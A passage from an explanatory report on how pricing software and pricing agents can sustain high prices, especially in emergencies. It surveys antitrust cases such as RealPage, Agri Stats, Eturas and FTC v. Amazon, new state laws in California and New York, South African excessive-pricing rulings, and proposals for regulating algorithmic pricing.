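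Pooling booking data would be especially valuable to sellers in an evacuation. A hotel with 40 empty rooms does not know whether the five hotels nearby are full, so it has some reason to keep its rate moderate. A service with access to all six hotels' bookings can detect when the other five are full and could raise the rate, because the next family has nowhere else to go.

Lower courts have also disagreed. In a 2024 case against Yardi, another rental software company, the judge accepted that the alleged scheme could be illegal without proof of its effects on the market. The judge in the renters' case against RealPage required that proof, because the landlords had not fully handed over their pricing decisions. Claims over Amadeus hotel software failed in 2026 because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged an agreement among the hotels. Claims against health insurers that used MultiPlan,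 a tool for deciding what to pay doctors, survived in July 2025. Morrison Foerster (2025) attributes this partly to allegations that MultiPlan told insurers how specific competitors set their rates.

The Justice Department has brought no criminal case over shared pricing software. A senior official, Daniel Glad, said in May 2026 that prosecutors could bring one if competitors knowingly agree to use software that sets prices from their private data.

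#### Agri Stats and Eturas

A pricing agent could use reports from Agri Stats, although the company does not sell such agents itself. It collected data on prices, output and costs from competing meat processors' accounting systems and gave the processors detailed reports, which it refused to provide to restaurants and grocers. Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats would stop sharing sales reports, private prices and company-level production data, and would sell most of its remaining information to any domestic buyer. The data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, so processors could not use the reports to track one another's current output during a month-long chicken shortage. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the deal a "slap on the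 wrist" for a firm that the group thinks should have closed.

A European case shows that courts may infer collusion from very little communication. In 2009 the operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian online booking system, told travel agencies in a message that it was limiting discounts to 3%, and the software enforced the limit. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. A software supplier that told all its petrol station clients to stop discounting during a fuel crisis would put them in a similar position.

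### Sellers that never agree

No court or competition authority appears to have found a violation where separately owned programs reached high prices without any agreement, shared service or deliberate scheme. The nearest case is *FTC v. Amazon*, in which the Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of using a program called Project Nessie for about a decade. Nessie allegedly predicted whether other online stores would follow an Amazon price increase, raised the price where they probably would, and kept it there if they did. The agency estimates the extra profit at more than $1 billion and says Amazon paused the tool at times to avoid detection. Amazon says it abandoned Nessie years ago and that the tool was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low.

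The FTC challenged Nessie under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act rather than the Sherman Act. Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't always require an agreement. In September 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the claim, which means the alleged facts could break the law if the agency proved them.

Schwartz argues that the scheme depended on what he calls gullible algorithms, simple rules that set a price based only on a rival's price. His example is two booksellers on Amazon who used pricing programs. One program always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a book that started at $106 would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds. The sellers took nearly two months to notice. With a maximum price, the programs would have stopped at a figure that nobody found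 odd.

A learning program can exploit such followers without anyone intending it. Suppose five of the six canister shops always match the price of the sixth, which uses such a program. On an ordinary day, the sixth shop keeps a sixth of all sales at any price, so trial and error leads it to €30, the cartel price. If the emergency leaves the town with 120 canisters, the same process leads to €55, whereas competing shops would charge €40.

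The FTC would find this case harder than Nessie. Schwartz cites a 1984 ruling that section 5 requires signs of oppressive conduct, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of an independent business reason. The five owners ticked a box marked "match competitor", and the sixth told its program to maximise profit. In an emergency, each can also point to the rush of customers as a business reason.

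### The new laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to common pricing algorithms, meaning pricing methods that several parties use and that draw on competitors' data, whether public or private. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends.

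The coercion rule requires no conspiracy among competitors. During a storm, a marketplace might violate it by hiding the offers of sellers who refused its recommended price for batteries. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, the rule can apply even when the recommended price is low. A marketplace that forced sellers to lower their prices to a limit calculated from rivals' prices might therefore need to show that it was enforcing the state's anti-gouging law, even though some attorneys general asked platforms to make such comparisons in 2020.

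New York's law covers only rented homes but is stricter. It prohibits setting rents on the recommendation of software "performing a coordinating function", and the plaintiff does not have to prove a separate conspiracy among the landlords. Connecticut has banned rental pricing services that use competitors' private data.

| How sellers reach the same high price | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California's AB 325 | New York's rent law |
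|---|---|---|---|
| One service pools their private data and recommends prices | Possibly, if the plaintiff shows an agreement | Yes, with a conspiracy or coercion | Yes, for rented homes |
| They buy the same tool, and each runs it on its own data and public prices | No, without further evidence of agreement | Only with a conspiracy or coercion | Depends on whether the tool coordinates them |
| Each runs a separate program, and the programs settle on high prices | No | No | No |

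Amazon's and Walmart's built-in repricing rules could count as common pricing algorithms in California, since thousands of sellers use them to follow competitors. There would still be no violation unless the sellers had conspired or someone had coerced them. Chen observes that a pricing agent a shop builds for itself probably falls outside California's law. A 2024 federal bill would presume an agreement when competitors share private data through an algorithm, but matching rules use public prices.

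### Excessive prices and dominant sellers

Outside the United States, competition authorities can sometimes challenge a high price directly. South Africa's Competition Act prohibits a dominant firm from charging an excessive price that harms consumers. Once the authority has made an initial case, the firm must show that its price was reasonable.

Babelegi, a small supplier of work clothing, raised its price for a box of dust masks about tenfold between the end of January and early March 2020. The firm had a tiny share of the mask market, and a firm with less than 35% counts as dominant under South African law only if it has market power. The Competition Tribunal inferred that power from Babelegi's ability to raise prices that much and still sell masks. It fined the company R76,040 (about $4,400). An appeal court later upheld the finding but cancelled the fine. In July 2020 the tribunal fined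 Dis-Chem, a large pharmacy chain, R1.2 million for increases of up to 261% on surgical masks.

Babelegi's increases came before the government declared a national disaster on 15 March, so the dominance rules covered weeks that a law triggered by a declaration would have missed. The tribunal ruled less than three months after the last of the prices at issue. Neither case needed proof of an agreement, and the same reasoning would apply to prices chosen by software. In the canister town, each shop has a sixth of the market but can charge €70 and sell all its canisters. Under the tribunal's approach, all six shops could be dominant throughout the blackout.

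That reasoning also treats scarcity as market power, which is its main weakness. A shop with ten canisters and 160 willing buyers can raise its price whether or not it faces competitors in normal times. The government's disaster regulations of March 2020 gave the authorities a more practical test, which compared a seller's price increase with its cost increase, and its margin with its average margin over the three months before March. A regulator could make these comparisons using a pricing program's records, much as New York's attorney general can check whether a seller preserved its margin.

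European authorities have been more cautious. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice set out a test for dominant firms' prices under Article 102. An authority first compares the price with cost, then considers whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. Britain, whose rules are similar, opened investigations into four pharmacies and convenience stores over hand sanitiser prices in June 2020 and had closed them all by September without finding a breach.

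Article 102 also applies to dominance by "one or more" firms, so in theory it could cover several sellers whose programs keep prices high together. An authority would have to show that the sellers could monitor one another, punish price cuts and ignore outside competition, and also that the price was excessive. No authority appears to have tried this against pricing software. An emergency would be a poor first case, because shops that have sold out don't cut prices, so there would be no cuts for rivals to punish.

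### Proposals for the remaining gap

Schwartz would require sellers who use pricing algorithms to avoid unreasonably gullible ones. He borrows the idea from proposals to hold developers liable for software that hackers can easily control. The duty would also cover suppliers of the algorithms, so Amazon or Walmart could correct a matching rule once for thousands of sellers. Congress would have to create the duty, because the FTC's existing powers probably do not extend this far. Schwartz would leave enforcement to the FTC, with no need to prove intent.

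The duty could lower prices in the canister town's emergency with 120 canisters. There, each shop that follows the leader to €55 sells 15 canisters and earns €675. A program that evaluated a price of €54 while its rivals stayed at €55 would calculate that it could sell all 20 of its canisters and earn €880, so it should cut. With only 60 canisters in town, a shop that cut from €70 to €69 would sell the same ten canisters and earn less. The duty would therefore put downward pressure on prices kept high by followers, without affecting prices kept high by scarcity.

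The rivals, however, would not stay at €55. If they match the cut at once, a program that learns from its own results will find that price cuts lose money and go back to €55. Schwartz expects collusion to become much less likely once algorithms do more than nominal analysis of whether to lower their prices. But Q-learning agents do try lower prices, and in the 2020 simulation they still captured most of the extra profit a cartel would earn. The duty is more convincing as a ban on the crudest matching rules than as a remedy for learning agents.

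The economist Joseph Harrington proposes a broader rule in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. He argues that courts look for communication because they cannot see a person's strategy, whereas a pricing program's strategy is in its code. The law could therefore prohibit algorithms that sustain high prices by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Investigators could read the code or test how the program responds to invented market data.

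Later experiments suggest that a ban on pricing programs that punish rivals for cutting prices would be harder to apply than it seems. The simulations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that what looks like punishment may not deter price cuts. The ban would also miss the linear pricing rules that MacKay and Weinstein describe, and extending it to linear responses would prohibit many harmless programs.

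Testing before deployment has the same problem. The result would also depend on which rivals the regulator chose and whether the test included a shortage, since a program that competes when every seller has stock might behave quite differently once a rival sells out. Chen doubts that anyone knows how to subject an algorithm to a general duty not to collude, and warns that the cost of compliance could leave the market for pricing software to a few large suppliers.

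A test for price gouging would be much easier. The examiner needs the program, a baseline price and the legal limit. The examiner can then simulate an emergency and check whether any posted price exceeds the limit. The rivals' programs do not matter, because the law restricts each seller's price separately.

Chen prefers narrow rules about what pricing software may do. Regulators could restrict the private data that shared services process, where the supplier is an obvious party to monitor. They could also change marketplace rankings so that sellers with a history of competitive prices attract more buyers, or limit how often prices change, as some petrol regulators have. In 2011 Austria restricted stations to one increase a day, at noon, with cuts allowed at any time, while Western Australia makes stations hold a price for 24 hours.

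Of these, a limit on price increases would help most in a sudden emergency. Spain's grid failed at around 12:30, so under the Austrian rule a ride-hailing company could not have raised its fares until noon the next day, and no one would have needed to declare or detect an emergency. The rule would also have prevented Sydney's hour of uncapped surge pricing. But sellers would have to choose each noon price with the next 24 hours in mind, and might set it higher as insurance. The Australian rule would also delay price cuts when supplies return.

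Chen also points to stock exchanges, where American rules halt trading after extreme price movements. A pricing agent could similarly freeze its price after a rise of, say, 20% in an hour until a person approved a further increase. Unlike a fixed cap, this would allow a large increase that somebody was prepared to justify.

### The risk of deterring useful price rises

The standard objection to all these proposals is that sellers would stop responding to real changes in supply and demand. The objection goes back to Donald Turner, an American antitrust scholar who argued in 1962 that sellers who take their rivals' likely decisions into account behave essentially like sellers in a competitive market. Under a vague rule, a canister shop could not tell whether charging €70 was a reasonable response to the blackout or grounds for a lawsuit. Grocers' reluctance to raise egg prices during the pandemic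 somewhat supports this objection.

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, replied that firms know when they are colluding tacitly, because sales staff press for discounts to win customers and managers repeatedly have to decide to refuse them. Schwartz accepts that this answer fails for matching rules, because sales staff and managers no longer argue over discounts. He argues instead that the duty would fall mainly on the large marketplaces and software suppliers that offer the simplest tools. These companies can afford to improve the tools, so small sellers would not have to give up automation.

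How much useful information a rule would suppress depends on what it restricts. To find the scarcity price, a shop mainly needs its own sales, stock and costs. It would still have these under a ban on pooling private data or on blindly copying a rival, so the price could still rise to attract a van from the next region. A complete ban on using rivals' public prices would suppress more, particularly after the emergency, when a shop that could not take account of its neighbour's price cut would be slower to make its own. Chen adds that inspectors would have to prove that a program had used the prices, since every seller can see them.

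The harm from limiting when prices can rise depends on the product. If a delivery takes a day, freezing the price until noon the next day delays little extra supply. Ride-hailing drivers can respond within minutes, so a fare freeze could keep some of them at home, although surge pricing seems to bring out few extra cars. The greater harm would probably be a shortage of unoccupied cars, as happened in New York on New Year's Eve in 2015, when Uber's surge pricing failed.
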